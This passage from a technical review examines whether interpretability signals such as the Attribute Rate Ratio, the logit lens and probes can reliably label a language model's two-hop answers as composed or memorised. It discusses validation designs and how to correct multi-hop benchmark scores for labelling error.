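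The direct set has 1,878 items. For 1,018 of these, the model still gave the right answer when the prompt kept the head entity but masked part of the relation. For another 728, it did so without the head entity. For the last 132, replacing words with synonyms changed the answer or made it wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that the model had memorised the wording.

The composed set has only 328 items. Each item had to pass all the shortcut tests and have a single correct answer. The model also had to answer both single-hop questions correctly and go through the expected bridge entity when asked to write out its reasoning.

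That leaves 2,522 items, or 53% of the total, in neither set. They passed the shortcut tests but failed a later check, usually because the model got a single-hop question wrong or because its written reasoning took another path. The researchers don't say how many failed each check. Some of the failures may reflect LLaMA 2 7B's limited ability to write out its reasoning, and so reveal little about how it answered the original question. The share of items in neither set was similar across the eight models tested, ranging from 44% to 56%.

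An internal signal would be most useful for these items, because the behavioural tests didn't settle them. The ratio's accuracy on them is unknown, so its accuracy on all 4,728 items could be anywhere from 42%, if it is wrong about all of these, to 95%, if it is right about all of them.

### What 90% accuracy means for one label

In LLaMA 2 7B, the ratio agreed with the reference label for 90.31% of the direct set (its specificity) and 87.78% of the composed set (its sensitivity). In numbers of items:

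| Reference label | Labelled composed | Labelled direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 288 | 40 | 328 |
| Direct | 182 | 1,696 | 1,878 |
| Total | 470 | 1,736 | 2,206 |

Of the 470 items labelled composed, only 288 (61%) are labelled correctly. The direct set is almost six times as large as the composed set, so a small error rate on direct items produces many false "composed" labels. A "direct" label is right 98% of the time, but 85% of the items in the two sets are direct, so a method that labelled everything direct would be 85% accurate, compared with 90% for the ratio.

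The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Composed share of the two sets | Specificity | Sensitivity | "Composed" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 15% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 61% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 19% | 91.2% | 88.3% | 71% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 13% | 89.4% | 85.8% | 55% |
| Pythia 12B | 13% | 90.0% | 86.6% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 17% | 91.1% | 87.9% | 67% |
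| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 21% | 91.5% | 88.3% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 21% | 92.1% | 89.0% | 75% |

The last column varies much more than the error rates, mostly because the share of composed items varies. If there were equal numbers of composed and direct items, 90% of LLaMA 2 7B's "composed" labels would be right. Judging how trustworthy a "composed" label is on a new benchmark therefore requires at least a rough estimate of how many of its items the model composes.

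The error rates may also be a little off. Pythia 6.9B's composed set has 87 items, and the reported accuracy on it is 85.79%. Getting 74 items right would give 85.06% and 75 would give 86.21%, so no whole number of items fits. Most of the other published rates have the same problem. They may be averages over several runs or windows of layers, but the researchers don't explain this. They also don't describe a separate test set. If they chose the layers using the same items, accuracy on new items is probably somewhat lower.

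A larger uncertainty is that "accuracy" here means agreement with the filters, which are sometimes wrong. Yao, Fang and colleagues' editing test suggests that Llama 3 8B composed about 65% of the answers that such a filter would count as shortcuts. If LLaMA 2 7B behaves similarly, about 660 of the 1,018 items that survived a masked relation were composed. The ratio differs from only 182 direct labels, so it would repeat the filter's mistake on at least 480 items.

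Researchers still rely on such filters when they study newer and larger models. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that carry the bridge entity to the answer in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. For each of five languages, they kept items for which the model knew both facts in that language and failed two ablated prompts in all five languages. In English, this left 10,059 items for Llama, which answered 3,538 of them correctly. They used such correct answers to study successful composition but did not check how the model reached each one.

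### Checks on the ratio

Yang, Sun and colleagues ran three further checks. The first, logit ablation, tests whether the bridge-related words affect the answer. The researchers convert the hidden state at the head entity into token scores and lower the scores of words related to the bridge entity, except those also related to the head entity. They slightly raise the scores of other words related to the head entity. They then convert the result back into a hidden state:

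h′ = (modified scores) W†

Here W† is the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. Applying this to windows of seven layers in LLaMA 2 7B and ten in LLaMA 2 13B lowered the probability of the correct answer, but by less in the 13B model.

This supports the idea that bridge-related information contributes to answers in the composed set. But the researchers report the result only for that set, so it doesn't show that direct items depend less on this information. The words they suppress can also relate to both the bridge entity and the answer. In the Imagine question, some words from pages about Lennon would also be about Ono, so suppressing them could directly remove part of the answer.

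In the second check, the researchers replaced the head entity, for example the Eiffel Tower with Big Ben. The AR of the original bridge entity fell from 58% to 15% in LLaMA 2 7B's composed set. However, any measure of how closely a hidden state relates to France should fall after that change. The check shows only that AR responds to the head entity, which would be true on either route.

The third check is more informative because the question stays the same. The researchers fine-tuned the models on text that paired the head entity with the answer, to encourage a shortcut. In LLaMA 2 7B's composed set, AR for the bridge entity fell from 58% to 27%, while AR for the answer barely changed (38% to 37%). A ratio based on these averages falls from 0.42 to −0.32, so the typical label would change from composed to direct, as it should if the fine-tuning worked. But the researchers don't report an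 independent test of whether the models had started using the shortcut.

The individual examples are less convincing. In one, fine-tuning lowered the ratio from 0.65 to 0.20, and in another, replacing the head entity lowered it from 0.75 to 0.42. All four values are positive, so both items would have kept their "composed" labels.

Yang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list the lack of rigorous verification as a limitation and describe their validation as indirect. They also say that shortcuts learned in training left few items for the composed set, and that a model's written reasoning may not match what it does internally.

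### Does a label only identify the relation type?

In Khandelwal and Pavlick's data, nearly every antonym-to-Spanish item looks composed and nearly every film item looks direct, so a label based on their score might reflect little more than the type of question. Such labels could still be highly accurate. Suppose a test has 100 antonym items, of which the model composes 90, and 100 film items, of which it composes 10. A method that labels every antonym item composed and every film item direct would be 90% accurate without using any internal signals, but it couldn't distinguish the film items the model composes from those it answers directly.

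The difference between the two tasks may arise because the model answers them by different routes. Film questions might have an unusually easy direct route. Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2", and Khandelwal and Pavlick mostly work with a single output token, so a correct answer may need only the right decade, which a model could estimate from the film's era without identifying the director. The lens may also be better at decoding ordinary words such as "authentic" than people's names, in which case the label would depend on what kind of thing the intermediate result is.

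Some of their results do suggest that the score measures more than the type of question. For example, scores varied widely within the add-and-double task. The comparison between high-scoring and low-scoring product items is better evidence, because it links the score to the effect of an intervention within one type. But it is quite limited, since the researchers inserted every state at the same layer and relative position, which they chose because intermediate results were usually most visible there. The model might use the intermediate result of a low-scoring item somewhere else.

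The type of bridge entity explains much less of the Attribute Rate Ratio's performance. Yang, Sun and colleagues' two sets have similar mixes of bridge entities:

| Bridge entity | Share of direct set | Share of composed set |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| Person | 24.9% | 20.7% |
| Work | 15.2% | 11.9% |
| City | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Organisation | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| Year | 10.0% | 15.9% |

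A method that used only the type of bridge entity, and labelled each type in the best possible way, would have an average sensitivity and specificity of about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for the ratio in LLaMA 2 7B. Using the answer type instead gives almost the same result. But these categories are broad. A question about the capital of a landmark's country and one about the official language of a person's birth country both have a country as the bridge entity, and models may handle them very differently. To rule out the possibility that such differences explain the ratio's performance, the researchers would have to report sensitivity and specificity separately for each pair of relations.

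Comparing two entities of the same type also reduces the problem. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* does this with models that have learned an edited fact, such as a person's new citizenship. It measures whether the hidden state for "that person's country" is closer to the model's usual representation of the new country or the old one. Since both candidates are countries, a general difficulty in reading countries shouldn't favour either. Across three models and three training methods, the models answered 36–45% of questions correctly when the state was closer to the new country in most of the relevant layers, against 14–24% otherwise. The models still got most questions wrong when the state was closer to the new country, and the measure predicts whether a model succeeds rather than which route it takes.

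The decisive test would compare items within one pair of relations and add an intervention. For the product questions, an experimenter could pair products whose maker the decoder can clearly read with equally well-known products whose maker it can't. The experimenter would then swap each maker for another company, at positions and layers chosen in advance, and record how much the scores for the two possible answers change. If the label tracks the route, the swap should have a clearly larger effect on items labelled composed. If the effect is the same in both groups, the label only reflects what the decoder can read.

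### Stated and unstated relations

The two methods also use different prompts, which makes their results hard to compare. Yang, Sun and colleagues state both relations, as in "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". Khandelwal and Pavlick usually give only ten solved examples and a new input, so the model has to work out how each input relates to its answer. They chose this format because naming the relations might bias the model towards composition.

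The choice of prompt format could easily affect the labels. A prompt that mentions "the director of Cape Fear" asks the model to identify a director before it gets to the birth year. A list of films and years doesn't mention directors, so a model might learn a single mapping from films to years. The same film could then be labeled direct in one format and composed in the other, and both labels could be correct.

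Yang, Sun and colleagues' results suggest that bridge entities who are people can be readable when the prompt states the relations. Their questions include the birthplace of the director of *Late Night* and the spouse of the director of *Titanic*, and about a fifth of the composed set has a person as the bridge entity. The ratio missed about 12% of LLaMA 2 7B's composed set. Even if all the misses were in that fifth, the ratio would have labelled at least about 40% of those items as composed. But the two studies also use different models and signals, so the prompt may not explain the difference.

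Khandelwal and Pavlick tried adding instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" to their prompts. The compositionality gap remained, but it shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. They report this for the models' answers but not for the visibility score. Computing the score on the same film questions with and without the relations stated would be an easy way to find out how much the label depends on the prompt.

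## What could serve as the truth, and how stable is a label?

Nobody can directly observe how a pretrained model answered a question, so Yang, Sun and colleagues had to check the Attribute Rate Ratio against behavioural filters, which also make mistakes. Models whose training data the experimenter controls could provide better reference labels. If no training text pairs the head entity with the answer, the model can't have memorised the pair. If some text does pair them, and the model can't combine facts it learned separately, it has probably memorised the answer.

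### Invented facts in ordinary language models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. The models learned the facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without doing so they did no better than chance on the 243 held-out questions.

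Three other conditions gave better results:

- When both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B scored above chance. The researchers suggest that Russ then predicts Showing directly, so the model may not have composed these answers.
- When the prompt supplied the facts, mixed with those of ten other chains, the model also had some success. But it didn't have to recall anything, which makes this a different task from the Imagine question.
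- When only the first fact was invented, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine it with a real one. It learned, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and could then use what it already knew about Scala, such as the name of its creator, Martin Odersky. Across 63 kinds of question, it knew over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. That is roughly 31% of those for which it knew both facts (0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65)).

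The last condition is the best source of composed answers, because no text could have paired Nadia with Odersky. Some correct answers will still be lucky guesses, about 8% of them if guessing works 2% of the time, so even a perfect labelling method would seem to miss 8% of the items counted as composed. The 450 trained chains are a good source of direct answers, since a model that can't compose the other 243 presumably memorised the 450.

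The researchers used the logit lens as a training signal rather than testing a bridge detector on these two groups. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for making the bridge entity readable at the end of the entity's description. The model learned to do this for the chains it trained on but not for new ones, and it still couldn't answer the held-out questions. On the trained chains, a detector would therefore find a clearly readable bridge entity even though the model had probably memorised the answer.

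### Does an unseen pairing rule out direct association?

A model might associate Nadia with Odersky directly even though no text mentions them together. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* shows how this can happen in a one-layer model that just adds up a score from each part of the question:

score(answer) = W[head, answer] + W[first relation, answer] + W[second relation, answer]

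The model trains on single facts and on examples that map each bridge entity to itself. The relations' scores mostly select the right kind of entity, such as a city, so the head entity's scores have to select the particular city. Training favours simple solutions in which related entities share a pattern of scores, so Russ's scores come to partly favour Showing, as Hay's do. For the simplest version of the task, the paper proves that the model then answers every unseen two-hop question correctly. It does this without computing Hay, because a single layer cannot perform an intermediate step.

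The paper also looks for such links in large pretrained models. It fine-tunes them on real single facts, then gives them prompts that omit the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". After fine-tuning, the models gave the right city a higher probability, especially on the two-hop questions they later answered correctly. This is consistent with a direct link, but a model could also guess that the prompt is about the novel's author and compose the answer. The editing test of Yao, Fang and colleagues suggests that Llama 3 8B often does this.

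A better experimental design could largely exclude such links. In the paper's small models, accuracy was nearly perfect when each head entity had one first relation and fell steadily as the number rose to nine. An experimenter could therefore give Nadia both a favourite programming language and a first programming language, with different creators. A direct link from Nadia to a creator doesn't depend on which language the question is about. If the model gives the right creator 20% of the time and the other creator 5% of the time, direct links that make both answers equally likely could explain at most a quarter of the correct answers.

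### The same question before and after grokking

Ideally, a reference set would include the same question answered correctly by both routes. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) came close in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, plus many two-hop questions. After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of the training questions but had never got more than 9.2% of the unseen combinations right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. Even after 2 million steps, though, the model still hadn't learned to combine facts that weren't part of any two-hop training question.

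Wang and colleagues then examined 300 training questions that the model answered correctly throughout. The logit lens showed the bridge entity in a middle layer both before and after grokking. They also replaced that layer's hidden state with one from a run with a different first relation. This very rarely changed the answer before grokking, but did so considerably more often as grokking progressed. They conclude that the model had mostly memorised the answers at first and later used the bridge entity. The model's improvement on unseen questions is independent evidence for this.

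Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, measured how often the lens succeeds at each stage of a similar training run. They applied it to the hidden state directly and also after inserting that state into another question and letting the model process it further:

| Where the first fact had appeared | Lens applied | Memorisation | After learning to combine familiar facts | After learning to use other first facts |
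|---|---|---|---|---|
| In two-hop training questions | Directly | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| In two-hop training questions | After further processing | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Only as a single fact | Directly | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Only as a single fact | After further processing | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

During memorisation, the model's correct two-hop answers are almost all direct, so they provide a test of a bridge detector on cases with a known route. The lens finds the bridge entity 92.1% of the time. If that rate holds for the questions the model answers correctly, the lens has a specificity of only about 8%.

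Word order may partly explain this. The second relation comes last in these questions, so a model that has learned the single fact is already about to output "Hay" after the equivalent of "Russ's spouse". In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the song comes last, and the model isn't about to output "Lennon" at that point. False positives may be rarer with that word order.

An intervention did much better. Ye and colleagues copied the state that should hold the bridge entity into a question with a different head entity and different relations. They counted a success only if the model then gave the answer that followed from the inserted entity and the new question's second relation. The intervention almost never succeeded during memorisation but did in the later stages, mostly in the middle layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a similar pattern. Its researchers replaced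 the bridge entity's representation with one of the same entity from another fact, and the answer stayed the same more often as the model got better at unseen questions. Both studies report average success rates, so we can't tell from them how often the test would mislabel an individual item.

The lens looks more useful in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies transformers that reuse the same parameters across layers. When the researchers added training questions that used the held-out facts in both positions, the lens showed the bridge entity for every correct answer to a held-out combination. When the added questions used these facts only as second hops, the models answered correctly without a readable bridge entity in the middle layers, and He and colleagues call these models "fake grokked".

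Their evidence for the difference in route comes mainly from the lens itself, so it is a weak test of the lens. But there is some independent support. After learning 2,000 new facts, the first kind of model could often combine a new first fact with an old second one, while the fake grokked models couldn't.

### Memorised answers that use the bridge entity

Wrong answers are clearer examples of memorisation, because the model can't reach them by combining the facts correctly. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and replaced about 5% of the training answers with random names. The models learned the wrong answers but still worked out the right ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, recovered the correct name more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by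 chance.

The researchers then erased the bridge entity, Adam's mentor, from the hidden states by removing the directions a linear probe could read it from. This made the memorised wrong answers much less likely, although it hurt correct answers to unseen questions more. Both a bridge detector and a removal test could therefore label a memorised answer as composed.

A swap might lead to the same mistake. If inserting another mentor disrupts the memory, the model could instead compose an answer from the facts and name that mentor's crush. Du and colleagues suggest that models output the composed answer when memory fails. The average size of the removal effect differed between the two groups, so a threshold might separate them, but it would have to allow for parallel routes.

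These cases also complicate the definition of composition. The model uses the mentor to retrieve the memorised name, but it doesn't use the fact about whom the mentor has a crush on. Anyone measuring how well a model combines facts should count these cases as direct association, and a reference set should label them that way too.

### From invented facts to natural ones

Most of these results come from small models trained only on symbols. Wang and colleagues gave each entity its own token by default, so they did not test their lens on names that begin the same way, such as John Lennon and John Legend. Sensitivity on real names could be much lower. Ye and colleagues say that large language models probably handle their richer knowledge differently, and they offer their findings only as preliminary guidance.

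Two studies come closer to ordinary language. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also used real Wikidata facts, written as sentences, to train models that pass their hidden states through the same layers twice. A GPT-style model got 79% of questions right when the second fact was new to two-hop questions and 66% when both facts were, compared with 97% and 84% on symbols. The training method seems to carry over reasonably well, but these accuracy figures don't measure how well a bridge detector works on natural text.

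Karmim and colleagues also used invented facts, but presented them as biographies of 100,000 people. Adding two-hop statements that didn't name the bridge entity raised accuracy on two-hop questions about the people in those statements to between 54% and 76%. When all the added statements named the bridge entity, accuracy stayed at 2%. For people who appeared in no two-hop statements, accuracy was 1–2% in every condition. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations specific to each person instead of a general ability to compose. If so, the models' correct answers could be another source of direct cases, but the study did not test a bridge detector or natural training text.

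The experiments with Nadia and Scala are closest to the real problem, because the model learned about Scala in ordinary training. But Balesni, Korbak and Evans couldn't explain why the models succeeded there and not when both facts were invented. Imagine and Lennon also appear together in thousands of different training sentences, while the model learned about Nadia in a short fine-tuning run. The link to Lennon might therefore be easier to read from the hidden states, and the model might be more likely to recall him even when the answer doesn't require it.

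### Two methods with the same average

Even without reference labels, researchers can check whether a label stays the same when they change something that shouldn't matter. There are at least four such checks:

- Paraphrases. The experimenter rewords the question and repeats the measurement. A changed label may be correct, because the model may take a different route when the wording changes.
- Layers. The experimenter moves the measurement to neighbouring layers. Here the model's route is the same, so a label that changes depends on an arbitrary choice.
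- Random seeds. A new seed might change which substitute songs a test uses or what a decoder writes. The label should survive this. It needn't survive retraining the model itself with a new seed, since that produces a different model, which may answer differently.
- Methods. Two methods label the same answers from the same model.

Comparing averages isn't enough for any of these. Suppose two methods each label 60 out of 100 items as composed:

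| | Method B: composed | Method B: direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: composed | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Method A: direct | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both methods give a composition rate of 60%, yet they disagree on 40 items. Two methods that assigned their labels at random, at the same rates, would agree on 52% of items (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

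kappa = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17

If two methods disagree on 40 of 100 items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 40. One method must therefore be wrong on 20 or more, so it can be at most 80% accurate. By the same reasoning, two methods that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of items. In the knowledge-neuron study of Mistral 7B, the rule and the intervention disagreed on at least 23% of the model's correct answers, so they can't both be 90% accurate on those answers.

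High agreement is less informative, because two methods can make the same mistake. During memorisation, Ye and colleagues' two ways of using the lens found the bridge entity in 92.1% and 97.1% of cases. If they covered the same cases, both found it in at least 89% of them, even though the model was hardly using the entity.

### Indirect evidence on stability

Studies of circuits, the parts of a model that matter for a task, show how much such measurements can vary. These studies use simpler tasks than two-hop questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about item labels.

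Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits for three tasks, including making a verb agree with its subject. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The circuits changed substantially when the researchers resampled the prompts, reworded them or altered the method's settings. Faster, approximate methods added noise, but even exact measurements in GPT-2 small varied a lot from one input to the next.

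Variation between inputs may be a reason to want item labels, because an average hides the difference when a component matters for one question and not for another. The more serious problem is that the effect measured for a single item also depends on which altered input supplies the replacement state. Swapping Lennon for Jay-Z may change the score for Yoko Ono by a different amount than swapping him for Stevie Wonder. An experimenter should therefore average over many replacements and report the spread.

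Paraphrasing can greatly change which circuit a model uses. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in the verb-agreement task. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Models also used different circuits for different templates in the other two tasks. However, two circuits could both compute Lennon as the intermediate answer and use that answer while sharing few connections, so the label can stay the same when the circuit changes.

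Wu and colleagues also explain why scores for some individual sentences look extremely bad. The usual score divides a circuit's effect by the whole model's effect, so it becomes erratic when the model's effect is small. The bridge entity's share of an answer has the same weakness. If changing the whole question shifts the lead between two answers by 20 points, an error of 2 points in the bridge entity's effect changes its share by 10 percentage points. If the lead shifts by only 4 points, the same error changes the share by 50 percentage points. It would be sensible to leave items with a small total effect unlabelled.

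### When a probe does the reasoning

Unlike the logit lens, a probe learns from labelled examples, so it may supply knowledge that the model isn't using. Du and colleagues therefore also used the logit lens on one of their tasks, four-digit addition, where a linear probe could predict the first digit of the sum fairly well just by learning which pairs of first digits go with which result. Similarly, a probe trained on hidden states from prompts about "Imagine" could itself learn that the song goes with Lennon.

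Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For the Imagine question, an experimenter would assign each song a random performer, keep that assignment fixed, and train a second probe of the same kind to predict it. The model can't represent these invented pairings, so the second probe has to learn them itself. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

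selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

If the probe scores 90% on real performers and 85% on random ones, most of its success could come from memorising songs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating such a small gap, called low selectivity, as inconclusive, because the hidden states may still contain information about the real performers.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example of how the score can mislead. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task that gave each word a random part of speech, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on the real task. It therefore looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test suggested the opposite. The word can be identified from the hidden states, as can the song in our example, so a flexible probe can learn any label that depends on the word.

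If the probe is tested on songs it has never seen, it can't succeed by memorising them. But it could still infer Lennon from other information in the hidden state, such as that the song dates from 1971 and is by a former Beatle. The model might represent these details without combining them into "Lennon". High selectivity wouldn't rule this out, because random labels destroy the real connection between such clues and the performer. The experimenter would have to check whether the probe confuses Lennon with similar musicians, and whether changing the information the probe reads also changes the model's answer.

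Another type of control can test whether a label only identifies the type of question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly when inserted into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. Their average advantage in AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) was about 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, about 0.28, on Llama 3.1 8B. For two-hop questions, the equivalent would be to shuffle the composed and direct labels among items with the same pair of relations.

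### The smallest study that would justify item labels

A validation study could combine the best parts of these designs in an ordinary open model such as Llama 3 8B.

1. Build the composed set from invented people and real bridge entities, like Nadia and Scala. Each person has two first relations that lead to different answers. The set consists of correct answers to two-hop questions that were not in the training data.
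2. Build the direct set from other invented people. For half of them, teach the first fact but also a false two-hop answer, for example that the creator of the person's favourite language, Scala, is Guido van Rossum. For the other half, teach a true two-hop answer without ever naming the favourite language. The first half is the harder test, because the model knows the bridge entity and may recall it.
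3. Use the same pairs of relations and the same wordings in both sets. Choose the method's layers, positions and threshold on different pairs of relations, then leave them fixed.
4. Label every item and report sensitivity and specificity separately for each pair of relations.
5. Repeat the labelling with several paraphrases, neighbouring layers, new random seeds and a second method, and publish the agreement for individual items.

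The study doesn't have to be large. If sensitivity is around 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 composed items (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138). Checking five pairs of relations to within 10 points each takes about 35 items per pair, or 175 in total. At the 20% success rate of the Scala experiment, getting 175 items takes roughly 875 questions. The direct set needs the same number of items but fewer questions, because models memorise answers reliably.

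Balesni, Korbak and Evans may already have enough composed answers for an overall estimate. They asked 63 kinds of question about roughly 20 people each, so a 20% success rate would give about 250 correct answers. But that would be only about four per kind, too few to tell whether a method detects composition or just the relations involved.

The last step tests the labels on real facts. The experimenter would label real questions that use the same pairs of relations, edit the first fact in each, and measure how far the answer moves towards the one the edited fact implies. Some edits won't reach the second hop, so even composed answers won't always change. But within each pair of relations, answers labelled composed should move clearly more often than those labelled direct. If both groups move about equally often, the study hasn't justified using the labels on real questions, even if they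 were accurate for Nadia.

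## How could item labels correct a multi-hop score?

A model that answers 600 of 1,000 two-hop questions correctly scores 60%, however it reached its answers. If a labelling method passed a validation study, researchers could use its item labels to turn that 60% into a measure of composition. Nobody seems to have published a multi-hop benchmark score reweighted with internal labels, so the main example here is hypothetical. It uses the sensitivity of 0.878 and specificity of 0.903 that Yang, Sun and colleagues reported for the Attribute Rate Ratio on LLaMA 2 7B.

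### Four ways to use the labels

Suppose a model answers C = 600 of N = 1,000 items correctly, with L = 200 of those correct answers labelled composed and the other 400 labelled direct. After allowing for wrong labels, the estimated number of correct answers that the model really composed is K = 182.

| Use of the labels | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | C / N | 60% |
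| Drop items labelled direct | L / (N − (C − L)) | 33% |
| Count only answers labelled composed | L / N | 20% |
| Weight each correct answer by its probability of composition | (sum of the weights) / N | 18% |
| Report two shares side by side | C / N and K / C | 60% correct, 30% of those composed |

A model that answers a question directly might also have been able to compose the answer, but the label doesn't show whether it could. Counting the 400 direct answers as failures puts the model's ability to compose on this benchmark at 20%, which is right only if it could have composed none of them. Dropping them gives 33%, which is right only if it could have composed a third of them, the same rate as on the remaining items. If it could have composed all 400, the correct figure is 60%.

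Reporting two shares avoids this choice. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do something similar with a behavioural test. They give models documents to read, delete the evidence for one hop at a time, and record how often a correct answer becomes wrong. On MuSiQue, a standard multi-hop benchmark, three recent models averaged 87.4% accuracy, but only 27.4% of the deletions made a correct answer wrong. Deleting a similar amount of background text left accuracy at 87.3%, so the losses came from the missing evidence, not from deletion in general.

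The 27.4% is an average over questions, not the share of answers that the models composed. A two-hop question contributes 50% if the model fails it after one deletion but not after the other, so the average could come from many answers that each depended on only part of the evidence. If a two-way label makes sense for most answers, K / C is easier to interpret because it counts answers.

### Comparing two models

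If a researcher drops items labelled direct, the denominator differs between models. Suppose a second model also composes 200 answers but gives only 100 direct ones. Its score is 200/900, or 22%, against 33% for the first model. The first model scores higher only because it answered more questions directly. If it learned direct answers to another 100 questions that it used to get wrong, its score would rise to 200/500, or 40%, without any new composition.

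SOCRATES has a related problem, because it scores each model only on items whose single facts that model can recall. To compare models, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore use comparative latent composability, which keeps an item only if every model can recall both facts. They also drop an item for all models if any one of them might have guessed the answer or gave it in an unusable form, such as a list of candidates. Every model is then scored on the same items. The equivalent rule for internal labels would drop an item for every model if any of them answered it directly.

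This rule can remove a lot of data. GPT-4o composed 438 answers by the paper's measure and scored 7.6%, which implies about 5,760 eligible items. Its lead over GPT-4o mini was 6.7 percentage points, or 118 items, which implies a common subset of about 1,760. Adding a third model can only shrink the subset further, which can change the first two models' scores. A label-based subset would probably also favour obscure facts, since one model that strongly associated Imagine with Ono would remove that question for all the others.

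Counting only composed answers keeps the denominator at 1,000 for every model. It is better for comparing how often models compose on a fixed set of questions, but it is biased against models that have learned more answers directly when used to measure how often models could compose.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Some of the 200 "composed" labels and some of the 400 "direct" labels will be wrong. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from imperfect diagnoses. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling*, which estimates the prevalence of schizophrenia from administrative databases, derives a correction by adding up true positives and false positives.

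The same steps work for item labels. Let θ be the true share of correct answers that the model composed. A "composed" label is either correct, which happens for θ × sensitivity of the answers, or a false positive, which happens for (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Therefore

labelled share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

labelled share = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

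and solving for θ gives

θ = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. In the example, the labelled share is 200/600, or 0.333, so

θ = (0.333 + 0.903 − 1) / (0.878 + 0.903 − 1) = 0.303

That is 182 of the 600 correct answers, and a score of 18%. To check this, suppose the model composed 182 answers and gave 418 directly. The method would label as composed about 159 of the composed answers and about 41 of the direct ones, for a total of 200.

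The correction estimates a total. It implies that 41 of the 200 "composed" labels and 22 of the 400 "direct" labels are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones.

It also supplies the weights for the third method. An answer labelled composed has an 80% chance of being composed (159/200), and one labelled direct has about a 6% chance (22/400). Adding these probabilities over all 600 answers gives 182 again, so weighting doesn't change the total when there are only two labels. Weighting could help if the researchers had a separate probability for each signal strength, since a ratio far above the threshold is presumably more reliable than one just above it.

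On the reference sets, a "composed" label was right only 61% of the time. The weights depend on how common composition is, so they can't be reused on a different benchmark. The same problem arises between relation types within a benchmark. Suppose one type has 100 correct answers, 10 of them labelled composed. Applying the overall weights would give an estimate of 13 composed answers, but correcting that type separately gives less than one.

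### How precise is the corrected score?

Suppose that the method labels only 60 of the 600 correct answers as composed. The labelled share is 0.10, and the formula gives θ = 0.004, or about two composed answers. A model that composed nothing would get about 58 "composed" labels by mistake (9.7% of 600), so 60 labels are no evidence of composition.

An interval makes this clearer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to tests in which one language model grades another's answers. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

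[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m0 + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m1] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the labelled share, n is the number of labelled answers (600), and m0 and m1 are the numbers of direct and composed reference items (1,878 and 328). The three terms in the brackets cover chance variation in the labelled share, in the measured specificity and in the measured sensitivity. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% intervals are:

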